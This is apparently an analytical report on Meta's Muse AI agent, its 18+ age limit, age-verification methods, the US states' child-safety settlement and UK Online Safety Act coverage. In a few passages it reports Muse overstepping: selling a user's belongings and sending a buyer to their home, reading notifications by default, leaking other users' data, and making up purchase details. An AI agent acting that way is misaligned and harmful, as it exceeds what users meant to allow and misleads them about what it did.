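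New Mexico stayed out of the deal because it had taken its own case to trial. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta on 6 August to pay $567 million and change how young people use its platforms. Florida also stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too lenient.

Under the settlement, under-18s get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must block most use between midnight and 6am. Neither rule applies to a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult, which helps to explain why the age-assurance terms are, according to Ortutay, the most detailed in the agreement. Meta must improve its age detection using its own and other companies' tools, submit to regular outside audits and meet targets for how often it mistakes a minor for an adult. When it removes a child under 13, it must also check the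 ages of that child's friends.

*Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (Stonelake, 2026) reports that the judgment took effect on 27 August and that the parties had 60 days to select an independent auditor, who will produce five annual reports. Within a year, Meta must apply its age-assurance system to every Facebook and Instagram user in the states that settled. As Stonelake describes it, the requirement does not cover users in the UK.

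Meta presented the settlement as an extension of its existing work to support teenagers and parents, and admitted no wrongdoing. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta marketing director who has sued the company, saw it as proof that Meta could have built these protections much earlier. Stonelake also pointed to gaps. The daily and overnight limits don't cover messaging, for example, and parents can override several of the protections.

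Digital rights campaigners objected for almost the opposite reason. In *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Greene (2026) argued that the agreement makes every user, including adults, undergo an age estimate that threatens their rights, and that parents can loosen the restrictions only if they receive a great deal of information about their teenager's online life.

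Greene is right that Meta cannot identify minors without assessing everyone. Estimating age from existing activity spares most adults from showing a passport, but requires Meta to analyse their behaviour. With document checks, Meta would learn less about how people behave, but many more of them would have to hand over identity documents. The settlement eliminates neither drawback, and how much each matters depends partly on how often the age estimates are wrong.

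### The reported flaw in Meta's age checks

The day after the settlement, Baller Alert's *Meta Age Verification Flaw Threatens $18 Billion Deal* reported a "major flaw" in the agreement. This meant that the new protections depend on technology that can mistake children for adults and adults for children, not that anyone had found a particular bug or security hole. The article drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Alexis Ingber, a communications professor at Syracuse University, told TechCrunch that "by and large, these technologies have failed."

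The evidence for such a broad verdict is mixed. Baller Alert cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that the accuracy of facial age estimation varied with the software, the quality of the image, and the person's age, sex and region of birth, and that no program was consistently best. Those tests are relevant to the selfie check that Meta offers through Yoti, but much less so to Meta's search for teenagers, which relies largely on what people write and do on their accounts.

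eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* pointed out that Meta had published no figures for how many teenagers that search finds, how many it misses or how many adults it wrongly flags. Meta says it has placed millions of accounts in teen settings this way, but that number doesn't show what share of the teenagers with false birthdays it caught.

Even an accurate system can wrongly flag many adults when most of the accounts it examines belong to adults. Suppose 100,000 accounts have adult birthdays, but 5,000 of them belong to teenagers. If the software classifies 95% of each group correctly, it finds 4,750 of the teenagers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 95,000 adults, another 4,750 people, so half of the accounts it moves into teen settings belong to adults.

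Teenagers also try to avoid detection. Nearly a third of UK children in an Internet Matters survey said they had got past an age check, according to SAN's *Meta announces new age-verification safeguards, but the kids aren’t having it*. The survey covered age checks in general rather than Meta's system. Software that reads profiles makes a false birthday less useful, because a teenager has to keep up the pretence in everything they post, but it has less to analyse if the teenager mostly watches videos and rarely posts.

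### Which apps the system covers

Meta introduced its search for teenagers who list adult birthdays on Instagram in the US, Australia, Canada and the UK, then extended it to the EU and Brazil in May 2026. On 9 November it announced that it would extend the system to Instagram users worldwide. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) reported that Meta expected to bring millions more teenagers into Teen Accounts. The announcement made little difference to Instagram users in the UK, who already had the system.

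Meta also said it had begun using the App Store's age information in Australia, where parents can choose whether Apple confirms a teenager's age range. Daily Pioneer's *Meta expands AI age checks on Instagram to identify teenagers worldwide* (2026) reported Meta's argument that protection would remain uneven as long as app stores and developers could choose whether to take part.

The table combines Meta's May post with reports of its November announcement.

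| Product | Teen Accounts | Search for teenagers with adult birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes | In the UK since 2025. Worldwide expansion announced on 9 November 2026 |
| Facebook | Yes | US from May 2026, with the UK and EU planned for June. Rollout continuing in November |
| Messenger | Yes | No separate rollout named |
| Threads | Not named | Worldwide rollout due to begin later in 2026 |
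| WhatsApp | Not named | Not named |
| Muse | Not named | Not named |

Muse was not yet public in May, which would explain why that month's post does not mention it. By 9 November it had been available in the US for two months, and people could use it through WhatsApp. Meta may apply the same technology to Muse or WhatsApp without saying so, and the list of apps does not show whether having a Teen Account on Instagram or Facebook would prevent someone from using Muse.

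## Muse launches abroad for adults and draws child-safety criticism, September to November 2026

Meta limited Muse to people aged 18 and over from its first day in the US, and applied the same limit in the UK 11 weeks later. In the meantime, critics had begun to argue that Muse didn't look like a product for adults. Its mascot is a furry cartoon creature. In September, Meta showed a pocket-sized Muse device, which journalists compared to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped virtual pet that was a children's craze in the 1990s.

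### Where Muse launched before the UK

Muse was available only in the US on 8 September, ABC News reported. It launched in Canada later that month. By 13 November it had also launched in Japan and Singapore and was due to reach India soon, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*

TechRadar described Muse as an 18+ product without distinguishing between countries. Meta probably set the same minimum age everywhere, but the limit is less clearly documented for Canada, Japan and Singapore than for the US and the UK.

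Meta's marketing suggested a broader audience than adults. Meta called Muse a personal agent "Built for Everyone" in the full title of its launch announcement. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had published a 6,500-word essay predicting that everyone would have a capable personal agent to help with their health, career and finances. He also promised PhD-level tutoring in the essay, according to ABC News. "Everyone" probably means people with no technical background rather than people of every age, but a 16-year-old revising for exams could easily think it included them.

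### Jolly and the Muse Charm

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described the mascot, Jolly, as smiley and fuzzy. Dellinger (2026), in *Don’t Believe His Lies*, an opinion piece for the technology site Gizmodo, thought it looked like a barely disguised Labubu, a furry collectible doll with a toothy grin. Users can choose a different name, look and voice for their agent.

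MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reproduces Meta's launch artwork, which shows Jolly beside the logos of apps that Muse can connect to, including the workplace messaging service Slack and the accounting program QuickBooks. Many children would like the creature, though few have any use for accounting software.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promoted Jolly with a series of joke posts on the social network X, some of them sexual, according to Dellinger. The posts suggest that Wang had adults in mind, although teenagers also use X.

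Zuckerberg presented the Muse Charm on 23 September at Connect, Meta's annual conference. Within hours, Moon (2026) compared it to a Tamagotchi toy in *Meta put Muse in a Tamagotchi like 'Charm' device*. The Charm looks like a digital keyring and has a 2-inch touchscreen, two cameras and a fingerprint sensor, according to Gizchina's *Meta Muse Charm Is Here* (2026). It has its own 5G connection, so it works without a phone. The screen shows the user's version of the mascot, but the user mostly controls the device by voice, according to a MacRumors report quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). Meta also presents it as a notetaker on its product page.

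Meta opened orders for its Muse Charm device on 1 December and launched it in the US two days later at $299. Bell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Charm is on sale now for $299* that customers have to ask their Muse agent to buy one, so the 18+ limit on Muse also restricts who can order the Charm. It is unclear whether Meta sets a separate minimum age for using the device.

### The warning from child-safety campaigners

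The main criticism, which TechRadar set out on 13 November, was that Meta labels Muse a productivity assistant for adults but the product looks more like a customisable toy. AI experts and children's digital safety campaigners told TechRadar that Muse and the Charm create severe risks for children and teenagers.

TechRadar was concerned about the cute design combined with what it described as always-on microphones and ambient recording, which picks up whatever is happening around a device. A cuddly appearance could make a child want the product and make people nearby less wary of being recorded.

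The worry arose partly because Meta had withdrawn its AI characters from teenagers in January, and Muse, like those characters, is a chatbot with a name, a face and a voice.

Critics make three separate claims: that Muse's design attracts children, that under-18s can use it despite the age limit, and that it collects information about children when an adult is using it. Each claim needs different evidence and a different remedy. A better age check would keep more teenagers out of Muse, but it would not stop Muse from collecting information about a toddler who is nearby while a parent dictates a note.

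### Whether the design attracts children

Much of the case relies on adults' impressions of Jolly and the Charm. Dellinger called the Charm's design kid-friendly but expected many adults to buy it as well. In *Meta’s new AI avatar feels like a distraction from the bigger picture*, published by the design magazine Creative Bloq, Fear (2026) complained that the avatar made an adult user feel infantilised. This supports the view that the design is childish, but showing that children are drawn to it would take something like a survey of teenagers or reliable data on who downloads the app.

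A friendly design also makes commercial sense for an adult product. In *What Meta Got Right With Muse*, Polat (2026), a product designer who had worked at Netflix and Peloton, found nothing fundamentally new in what Muse could do, since other agents had offered its main abilities for over a year. But those agents took some tinkering, and Polat thought Muse might be the first to make sense to the average consumer. Polat credited its design and marketing, along with the advertising business that helps Meta offer it so widely. Muse had by then spent some time at the top of the US App Store. Its popularity doesn't prove that the design was responsible, but Polat's account explains the cuddly mascot without assuming that Meta wanted to attract children.

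Cute characters are common in adult products. In the UK, the price comparison site Compare the Market has long used cartoon meerkats to sell insurance, and has given cuddly versions to customers. Adults also collect Labubu dolls. A design can appeal to adults, as Meta presumably intended with Jolly, and to children as well. A 14-year-old who likes the meerkats has no reason to compare car insurance, but could enjoy talking to Jolly and might find Muse useful for homework or shopping.

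Dellinger was more worried about the mascot's effect on people in general, arguing that a playful character would get them used to carrying an AI device that listens to them. They might then sign up for Muse, play with it for a while and forget to withdraw the permissions they had given it.

In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, Calli Schroeder, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, objected to the word "agent" because it can suggest that the software thinks like a person or has a duty to act in the user's interests. A smiling character with a name the user has chosen could easily strengthen that impression. Adults can make this mistake too, but children are probably more likely to trust the character and less likely to ask what happens to the information they share.

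A design's appeal to children also matters under the ICO's Children's Code.

### Whether under-18s can get in

The minimum age is Meta's most direct answer to the criticism that Muse is unsafe for children, but the more children get past it, the weaker that answer is.

Muse has about 14 million downloads and 11.2 million accounts, according to estimates in 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*. The share of accounts belonging to under-18s is not publicly known, but 1% would be 112,000 children.

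On 23 November, the day before the UK launch, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into Muse, prompted mainly by reports that it had profiled users and exposed private data. His office gave Meta 30 days to respond to a civil investigative demand, a formal request for documents that a US state can use before deciding whether to sue. MadRobot reported that the demand covers minors' use of Muse and how well its age verification works.

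The demand shows that the state considers underage use worth investigating, but it does not establish that children are using Muse or that the checks have failed. If Meta hands over the documents, the investigators may learn how many suspected minors it has found and how. That information would be much better evidence than people's impressions of the mascot.

The Charm, the version of Muse that looks most like a toy, may be harder for a child to use unaided than the app. It costs $299, and the buyer needs access to a Muse account. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Muse Charm launches in the US* that the button for summoning the agent includes fingerprint identification. If the button responds only to a registered finger, a child would find it harder to use a parent's Charm than to open the app on an unlocked tablet.

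But a fingerprint identifies a person without showing their age. A parent could buy a Charm, register a child's finger and hand it over. The Charm's appearance makes this easier to imagine than it would be with ordinary office equipment. Meta says the Charm gives access to the same Muse that already remembers things about its user, so a child using a parent's device could be talking to an agent that knows the parent's plans and has permission to act on the parent's behalf.

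### What Muse collects about children when adults use it

An adult who uses Muse can give it a lot of information about a child. A parent's inbox may contain school reports, medical appointments and messages from other parents. Muse is also meant to remember details about people who have never signed up, such as the dinner guests in Meta's example. For a children's party, it would remember which guest has a nut allergy. Many parents would find that helpful, and Muse probably couldn't plan the party well without it.

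It is less clear how much information Muse holds about children beyond what a parent deliberately gives it. The Montana demand covers the creation of any profile or page "for every person in the user's life", according to MadRobot. A user's own children would be obvious subjects. 96.7 KISS FM said the investigation followed reports that Muse built profiles of users' friends and family. The inquiry has yet to establish what those profiles contain or whether Muse makes them of children.

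The Reuters report of 18 November gives more specific examples, though from a small group of users. It draws on internal posts in which Meta employees said Muse had sent them information that seemed to belong to other people, including bank balances and a message about a childcare request they had not made. The employees suspected a mix-up between accounts. If the request came from another family's account, Muse had told a stranger about that family's childcare. But Reuters also reported that Muse had made up information about purchases, so it may have made up the childcare request too.

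Another employee reported that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. A colleague had been startled when Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption protects a message while it travels between phones, but a notification can display the text after it arrives. With that setting on, Muse could see a teenager's private message to a parent. The teenager would have had no say and might not know that the parent used Muse.

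The evidence about recording is weaker. TechRadar described always-on microphones, and Dellinger described an AI that would always be listening for its owner's voice, but both wrote before the Charm went on sale. According to the MacRumors report quoted by Tsai, pressing a button on the side activates the AI. That sounds less intrusive than constant listening, but the microphone could still be active at other times.

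Even a device that records only on request will pick up other people. If a parent uses the Charm to take notes during a conversation at home, a child who interrupts may end up in the recording. The cameras raise the same problem at a playground or a swimming lesson. Phones can do this too, but people usually notice a phone pointed at them and may pay less attention to a cartoon on a keyring. Concern about small recording devices also extends beyond children. Hutchinson cited a report in The Guardian that the UK parliament would ban smart glasses and other wearable devices capable of recording.

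Meta's public assurances about Muse cover only part of this. At launch, Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). If Meta keeps that promise, what a parent tells Muse about a child should not be used to target advertisements, but Muse can still store the information and use it in later tasks.

Meta also said that each person stays in control of their own Muse. In a family, the adult therefore decides what Muse may read and what it should forget. This is reasonable for a three-year-old, whose parents make most such decisions anyway, but harder to defend for a 15-year-old's private messages, or for the other children at a birthday party, whose parents may never have heard of Muse.

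## How age is checked in the app, on muse.ai and in WhatsApp since the UK launch

Meta opened Muse to adults in the UK on 24 November 2026, through iPhone and Android apps, the muse.ai website and WhatsApp. The 18+ limit covers all of them, but it is not publicly clear how Meta checks whether a new user is 18 or over.

KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*, a consumer guide published that afternoon, describes Muse as available to "anyone aged 18 and over in the UK". It covers the controls Meta promises over connected accounts, payments and memory, but mentions no age check. Meta's US announcement in September mentioned neither a minimum age nor an age check, although the limit already applied.

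A company may have good reasons not to publish the details of an age check, since children could use them to get round it. Muse may therefore have a check that Meta hasn't described, but without a description parents can't tell whether the age limit is enforced or only stated in the terms.

### The UK terms and what is known about each route

Muse has separate terms of service for the UK. Bambridge compared them with the US terms in a Politico article, *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability* (2026), and found that the UK terms give consumers far more protection. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), Meta had revised the terms in talks with the CMA, the competition and consumer regulator, which did not say which clauses had changed. Nothing suggests that the age limit was one of the changes.

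Public discussion of the launch was mostly about data. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta expands Muse to the U.K.*, linked the launch to security concerns about what user data the agent might be accessing. The ICO's launch-day statement doesn't mention age or children.

| Route | Published | Not publicly clear |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone and Android apps | Meta offers both in the UK, to adults only | Muse's age rating in each store, and what the sign-up step asks |
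| muse.ai | Meta offers Muse there, to adults only | Which account a user needs, and whether Muse uses the age on it |
| WhatsApp | Users can message Muse there. WhatsApp itself is open from 13 | Whether the user must first set up Muse elsewhere or link a Meta account |
| Later checks on existing users | Nothing specific to Muse | Whether Meta looks for under-18s on Muse, and what it does when it suspects one |

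### The iPhone and Android apps

An app's store rating can differ from the minimum age in its terms. The rating mostly reflects content, such as violence or sexual material, and depends on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. UK banking apps often have the lowest rating even when the account is only for adults. Apple lets developers choose a higher rating than the questionnaire produces, so Meta could match Muse's rating to its terms. KBY Technologies doesn't report Muse's rating in either store.

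The difference matters on a phone that a parent has set up for a child. If Muse has an adult rating, the parent's restrictions can block the download before the child sees a sign-up page. If the rating is 13, the same restrictions would let a 15-year-old install the app, and Meta's sign-up step would have to keep the teenager out. On a phone with no restrictions, even an adult rating may only inform the user. It is also unclear how far Apple or Google checks that a UK customer is an adult before they download Muse.

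Meta wants app stores to pass users' ages to apps, and it has begun using Apple's age information in Australia. There is no evidence that Muse uses this information in the UK, although doing so would be consistent with Meta's position.

Reporters' tests don't establish what happens at sign-up. The BBC's technology editor used Muse for a week before the launch. KBY Technologies reports that this test was about what Muse did once it was running, and that the editor found its constant requests for permission reassuring but annoying, and some of the replies it wrote embarrassing. After a few days of testing in the US, Bell (2026) reported in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that there was very little to learn before starting.

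An adult who signs up easily learns little about what a teenager would see, because Meta may compare the user's recorded age with the limit in the background, which an adult might never notice. A better test would use accounts with different recorded ages, as Common Sense Media did when it tested Meta AI in 2025. This would show whether Muse refuses a user whom Meta already believes to be 15, which is the least an 18+ limit should achieve.

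### The muse.ai website

The age check on muse.ai depends largely on which account Muse requires. It may be a Meta account, the login for Meta's virtual reality headsets and some other products, but this is not clear. People aged 13 or over can manage their own Meta account, and children aged 10 to 12 can have one with their parents' help, though these ages may vary by region.

Meta asks for a date of birth on these accounts, partly to make sure that "features and apps are appropriate for you". It therefore has the information it needs to refuse a 15-year-old who gave their real birthday. The company's UK terms for headsets and related products also require accurate registration details. Under those terms, other Meta products used on a headset keep their own minimum ages, so someone old enough for an account may still be too young for some of them.

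Such a rule would fit Muse well, but Meta doesn't explain in the headset terms how it enforces the rule. If Meta takes the birthday from an existing account, the age check can be no more accurate than that birthday. If Meta asks users to enter their birthday again, the answer might conflict with the one on the account, and Meta would have to decide which to use.

Meta has a stronger check for headsets. It may ask users aged 13 or over to confirm that they have the right type of account by uploading identification or using a credit or debit card. Meta charges the card $1, or the local equivalent, and refunds it within five to seven working days. The card check may be adequate for separating teenagers from younger children, but under-18s in the UK can have debit cards, so it would be poor evidence that a Muse user is an adult. Nothing links the headset check to Muse.

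### WhatsApp

WhatsApp's minimum age in the UK is 13, down from 16 before April 2024. A 15-year-old is therefore old enough to use WhatsApp but three years too young to message Muse.

WhatsApp has traditionally identified people by their phone numbers. A phone number doesn't show its user's age, and a parent often pays for the contract. It is unclear whether WhatsApp now holds a date of birth for every UK user, and whether Muse has access to it.

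Meta said in its US announcement that people could talk to Muse "in the Muse app or directly in WhatsApp". This could mean that new users can join through WhatsApp, or only that existing users can talk to their agent there. If users must first sign up in the app or on the website, any age check there also covers WhatsApp, but WhatsApp needs its own check if they can start by sending a message.

Muse has to link each person to a virtual machine, connected accounts and a way to pay, so it needs some kind of user record. That record could be a Meta account with a birthday, which Meta could compare with the age limit. It could also be little more than a phone number, in which case Meta would have to ask for the user's age and decide whether to believe the answer.

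Meta also plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses in the UK in the coming months, according to KBY Technologies. The same questions about accounts and ages will apply there.

### If Meta later suspects that a user is under 18

On Instagram, Meta moves suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts, which let them keep using the app with restrictions. Muse has no known teen version, so the 18+ limit implies that Meta would have to suspend a suspected teenager or ask for proof of age. Meta's actual procedure for Muse is not publicly known.

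Closing an agent is also more complicated than closing a chatbot. Suppose Muse is waiting for a refund from a shop and has access to an email account when Meta decides that the user is 16. Stopping Muse at once would protect the user from further mistakes but might leave the refund unclaimed. Meta would also have to decide what to do with the saved logins and the information Muse has stored, including details about the user's friends and family.

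A 16-year-old may be harder to identify on Muse than on Instagram, because many of the clues that suggest a teenager on a social network would suggest a parent on Muse. According to KBY Technologies, one of Meta's UK examples is sorting the school calendar. A user who asks about exam dates, school shoes and a lift home from football could be a teenager or a parent. The wording of the requests and the contents of the inbox would help distinguish them, but software would have to analyse some very private material to find these clues.

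Meta's privacy promises may limit that kind of analysis. The company says that a user's information and logins stay on Muse's virtual machine and "not in Meta's other services". In September it announced a future option, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Meta would then be unable to read the conversations or search them for signs that the user was a child. It could still run a check at sign-up, use age information from outside the machine, or have software on the machine report only whether the user appeared to be under 18. Meta did not say in its announcement which of these, if any, it intends to use.

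### Three 15-year-olds

The limit's effect on a teenager probably depends on what Meta already knows about them. For example, Aisha, Ben and Callum are three imaginary 15-year-olds in the UK, none of whom is allowed to use Muse.

Aisha is 15. Her Instagram account has her real birthday, and Meta has made it a Teen Account. She should be the easiest kind of underage user to stop, because if she tries to use Muse with that account, Meta only has to compare the birthday it already holds with the minimum age. This requires no passport or face scan and doesn't inconvenience adults. It isn't known whether Muse requires an account with a birthday, or whether it makes the comparison when it gets one.

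Ben told Instagram that he was born in 2001. If Muse relies on that date, it will treat him as an adult. The measures most likely to stop him are an independent age check and Meta's search for teenagers who gave adult birth dates, which already covers Instagram in the UK. That search might have moved Ben into a Teen Account before he tries Muse. Meta would then have both an adult birth date for him and its own conclusion that he is a teenager. A sensible system would pass that conclusion to Muse, but it is not known whether Meta does this.

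If Ben joins Muse in January and Instagram identifies him as a teenager in March, Meta would need to pass that conclusion to Muse. Otherwise Instagram would restrict who can message him while Muse continued to read his email and place orders for him.

Callum is old enough to use WhatsApp but has never used Facebook or Instagram, so Meta may have no birthday to compare and no posts to analyse. If Muse on WhatsApp requires a linked account, he would have to create one and give a date of birth, which should stop him if he answers honestly. If it doesn't, Meta would need to ask his age in the chat or use some other evidence. We don't know which of these happens, so his is the case where it is least clear from the public evidence what would keep a teenager out.

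His situation may become more common. Ministers do not intend to include WhatsApp in the government's minimum age for social media, so once the rule applies, many 15-year-olds may have no other account with Meta. The rule should reduce the number of teenagers in Ben's position, because the platforms will have to check ages more strictly, but it would also leave Meta with less information about the teenagers who remain on WhatsApp.

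### Why Meta might have chosen 18

Meta gave no reason for the limit in its US announcement, so any explanation is an inference. It also has to account for Meta letting 13-year-olds use Meta AI. If conversation with a chatbot were the only concern, Muse and Meta AI would probably have the same minimum age.

The obvious difference is that Muse takes actions for its users. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches Muse in the EU*, described a user who had inadvertently given Muse permission to sell things on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for second-hand sales, without fully realising what this allowed. Muse sold some of the user's belongings and arranged for the buyer to collect them from the user's home. This is alarming and possibly expensive for an adult, but if the user were 14, Muse would have sent a stranger to a child's home.

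#### Contracts with under-18s

Contract law gives Meta a further reason to prefer adults. In England and Wales, people under 18 can make contracts, but the other side often can't enforce them. The main exception for shopping is for "necessaries", which section 3 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 defines as goods that suit the young person's condition in life and actual needs. The buyer must pay a reasonable price for these.

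The test depends on the buyer as well as the goods. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge student, then legally a minor, over clothes that included 11 fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had enough clothes. A shop that receives an order from Muse is in a similar position. School shoes for a 15-year-old who has outgrown the last pair are probably necessaries, while a fourth pair of expensive trainers probably isn't, but the shop can't tell what the child already owns.

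A contract for a package holiday would be even harder to enforce. The teenager could refuse to pay the balance, but the travel company would generally still have to provide the holiday. If the teenager had received goods without paying, a court could order the teenager to return them under the Minors' Contracts Act 1987, although going to court is slow for a small purchase such as a pair of trainers.

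People in Scotland generally have full capacity to make contracts at 16 under the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991, although a court can set aside a seriously harmful contract made at 16 or 17 if the person applies before turning 21. On contract law alone, Meta could have admitted 16-year-olds in Scotland but not in England. A single limit of 18 avoids having different rules within the UK. It also suits most of the other places where Muse is available, though the age of majority is 19 in some Canadian provinces, including British Columbia.

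The same law affects Meta's agreement with the user. Meta couldn't count on enforcing a paid subscription, or a clause that limits its liability, against a 15-year-old. This matters more because Bambridge found that Meta is responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK than in the US, so a dispute over a child's order might involve Meta as well as the shop and the parent whose card paid. But UK liability can't be the original reason for the limit, because Meta had already set it at 18 in the US.

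Contract law doesn't require an agent to be for adults only, although it makes 18 a convenient age limit for Meta. Teenagers buy things online every day, and shops accept the small risk that one will refuse to pay.

#### Shops and payment services

The UK partners Meta named at launch include Sainsbury's, Ocado Retail, Marks & Spencer, Argos, Currys, ASOS, JD Sports and Jet2. Anyone too young to have an account with a shop would also be too young to link it to Muse, so an agent open to 13-year-olds would have to track each partner's minimum age.

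It is illegal to sell alcohol to anyone under 18, and in England and Wales the same is true of most knives, including kitchen knives. Supermarkets must do their own age checks whoever places the order, often on delivery, and Muse's age limit doesn't replace those checks. The limit would reduce the number of orders refused at the door, and it means Meta doesn't have to build an agent that recognises restricted products in every shop's catalogue.

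Payment may also have influenced the decision, since Link and Shop Pay each have their own terms for customers, but it is unknown whether those terms affected Meta's choice. They could explain only part of it, because much of what Muse does involves no payment. Meta could have offered teenagers a version that organised homework and calendars but couldn't buy anything.

#### Meta's recent history with teenagers

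Building that version would have taken time, and the timing was poor. Meta had withdrawn AI characters from teenagers in January. It settled the US states' claims about harm to young users on 26 August and launched Muse 13 days later. Releasing an agent to 13-year-olds that month would have invited questions from those states' attorneys general. The settlement itself probably didn't determine the age limit, because Meta must have planned Muse well before it, but the litigation and the criticism of Meta's chatbots had been going on for much longer.

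An adults-only launch also lets Meta find faults before deciding whether to admit teenagers. This would be cautious if the age limit works. If many teenagers get in anyway, they will be using a product Meta designed for adults, possibly with fewer protections than a teen version would have had.

Meta most likely set the limit at 18 because Muse can do more damage than a chatbot, adults are easier to contract with, and the company had little to gain from another dispute about children. The evidence doesn't show which reason mattered most.

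### The EU launch

Meta launched Muse in the EU on 7 December, 13 days after the UK. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) introduced it with examples such as booking a ski weekend in the French Alps and finding presents at Berlin's Christmas markets. The company statements Hutchinson quotes cover privacy and control but don't mention age. They say users choose what Muse can access, approve important actions and can ask it to forget things.

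It is therefore unclear whether the 18+ limit applies in the EU, or whether Meta checks age there the same way as in the UK. A lower limit would be surprising. The age of majority is 18 in every EU country, so the argument from contract law is at least as strong as in the UK, and the European Commission had already made a preliminary finding in April that Facebook and Instagram were failing to keep out under-13s. Even if the limit is the same, the checks could differ, because Meta has introduced its age-detection tools in different countries at different times. For example, Instagram's search for teenagers with adult birthdays reached the UK before the EU.

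## What UK law requires of Muse and how well age checks work

No UK law requires personal AI agents to be limited to adults, so the 18+ limit on Muse is Meta's own rule. The law may still affect how strictly Meta has to enforce it, depending largely on whether the Online Safety Act covers Muse. Ofcom has not publicly said whether it does.

Meta has to make the initial decision about Muse itself, because Ofcom doesn't normally rule on each service before it launches. Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* estimates that the Act could cover more than 100,000 services, and says new types will come from areas such as generative AI.

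### Whether the Online Safety Act covers Muse

The Act covers search services, user-to-user services and services that publish pornography. Meta doesn't offer Muse as a source of pornography, so the question is whether Muse counts as a search service or a user-to-user service.

#### Searching the web

The case for treating Muse as a search service is fairly strong. Radar Digital lists researching products and comparing prices among Muse's tasks. If a user wants the cheapest washing machine that will fit under a worktop, Muse could look at Currys, Argos and several other shops and report back.

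A service that searches more than one website can count as a search service even if it looks nothing like Google. In its 2024 open letter, Ofcom gave the example of a standalone AI tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums. Muse could presumably do the same.

In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, two ministers, Hanson and Levitt (2026), described the chatbots outside the Act as drawing only on their underlying model. Muse also differs from these chatbots because it has a web browser.

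Meta could argue that Muse is more like a browser operated by software than a search engine. A browser lets people visit any number of websites, but that doesn't make it a search engine. If Muse types a query into Google and opens the first result, Google has done the searching. Many of Muse's tasks, such as repeating a grocery order or sorting a calendar, involve little or no searching.

This argument has two weaknesses. The Act covers services that include a search engine among other features, so the calendar tasks don't help Meta much. Ofcom's letter also counts tools that modify an existing search engine's results or help deliver them.

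Even if Muse is a search service, it may be hard to tell which of its answers the duties cover. Parliament wrote the rules with lists of links in mind. They cover what a person encounters in the search results or by clicking on a result, but not what the person finds by clicking further on another company's website. If Muse does the clicking for the person, opening a result, following two more links and summarising the last page, the Act does not make clear whether the duties cover the summary.

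#### Sharing with other users

The case for treating Muse as a user-to-user service is weaker. According to Axios, people talk to Muse in a chat that resembles a text thread. They can customise their agents, but Ofcom's letter was about chatbots that people create and make available to others. Nothing public clearly indicates that Muse has a group chat or a library of other people's agents.

However, Muse can send things to other people, such as an email to a friend or an advert for a sofa on Facebook Marketplace. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that a service is exempt if the only content its users can share is email, text messages or one-to-one live calls, so email makes little difference. The sofa advert is user content, since the Act includes content that a person creates with an automated tool. But the buyer sees it on Facebook,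 which the Act already covers, and doesn't need to use Muse.

A fairly small product change could alter this. If Meta let two friends plan a holiday in the same conversation with Muse, the agent would closely resemble the group-chat example in Ofcom's letter.

#### Muse inside WhatsApp

WhatsApp is a user-to-user service, and its messages are not SMS, so the exemption for text messages doesn't apply. In its 2025 explanation of the rules, Ofcom said the Act covers a chatbot that is part of a regulated service. On that reading, the Act covers Muse in WhatsApp, even if it doesn't cover the same agent on muse.ai.

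Although WhatsApp is covered, Muse's private replies to a teenager may fall outside the duties on user-to-user services. Those duties concern content from one user that another may encounter. The Act can treat a bot as a user only if the service's provider doesn't control it, and Meta controls both Muse and WhatsApp.

Ofcom's *Regulation checker* defines a combined service as a user-to-user service that includes a search engine, and says it must meet the requirements for both types of service. If Muse is a search engine, including it in WhatsApp could make WhatsApp a combined service.

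Muse is probably covered, mainly because it can search many websites. Meta could reasonably argue in good faith that it isn't, and only Ofcom or a court can settle the question.

### The children's access assessment

If the Act covers Muse, Meta has until 24 February 2027, three months after the launch, to assess whether children are likely to use it. Meta doesn't have to publish the result.

The 18+ label isn't enough in the assessment to show that children have no access. Only effective age verification or age estimation can show that, and copying an unverified birthday from an Instagram account doesn't count as either.

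Meta's software for finding teenagers on Instagram could well count as a form of age estimation, as Meta might argue. But Meta would also have to show that the software keeps children out of Muse, and software that finds a 15-year-old after two months of use hasn't kept that child out.

Without an effective check, Meta would have to consider how many children use Muse and whether it is the kind of service that attracts them. Radar Digital reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up agents in the first six weeks. At the same rate per person, about 1.8 million people in the UK would have agents by early January. If 1% of them were under 18, that would be 18,000 children, which Meta would struggle to call insignificant. The real share of children could be much higher or lower.

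#### How the mascot could count

A service can also meet the test if it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number of children, regardless of who uses it now. In its guidance on these assessments, Ofcom tells providers to consider whether the service benefits children, whether its content or design appeals to them, and whether children are part of the company's commercial strategy.

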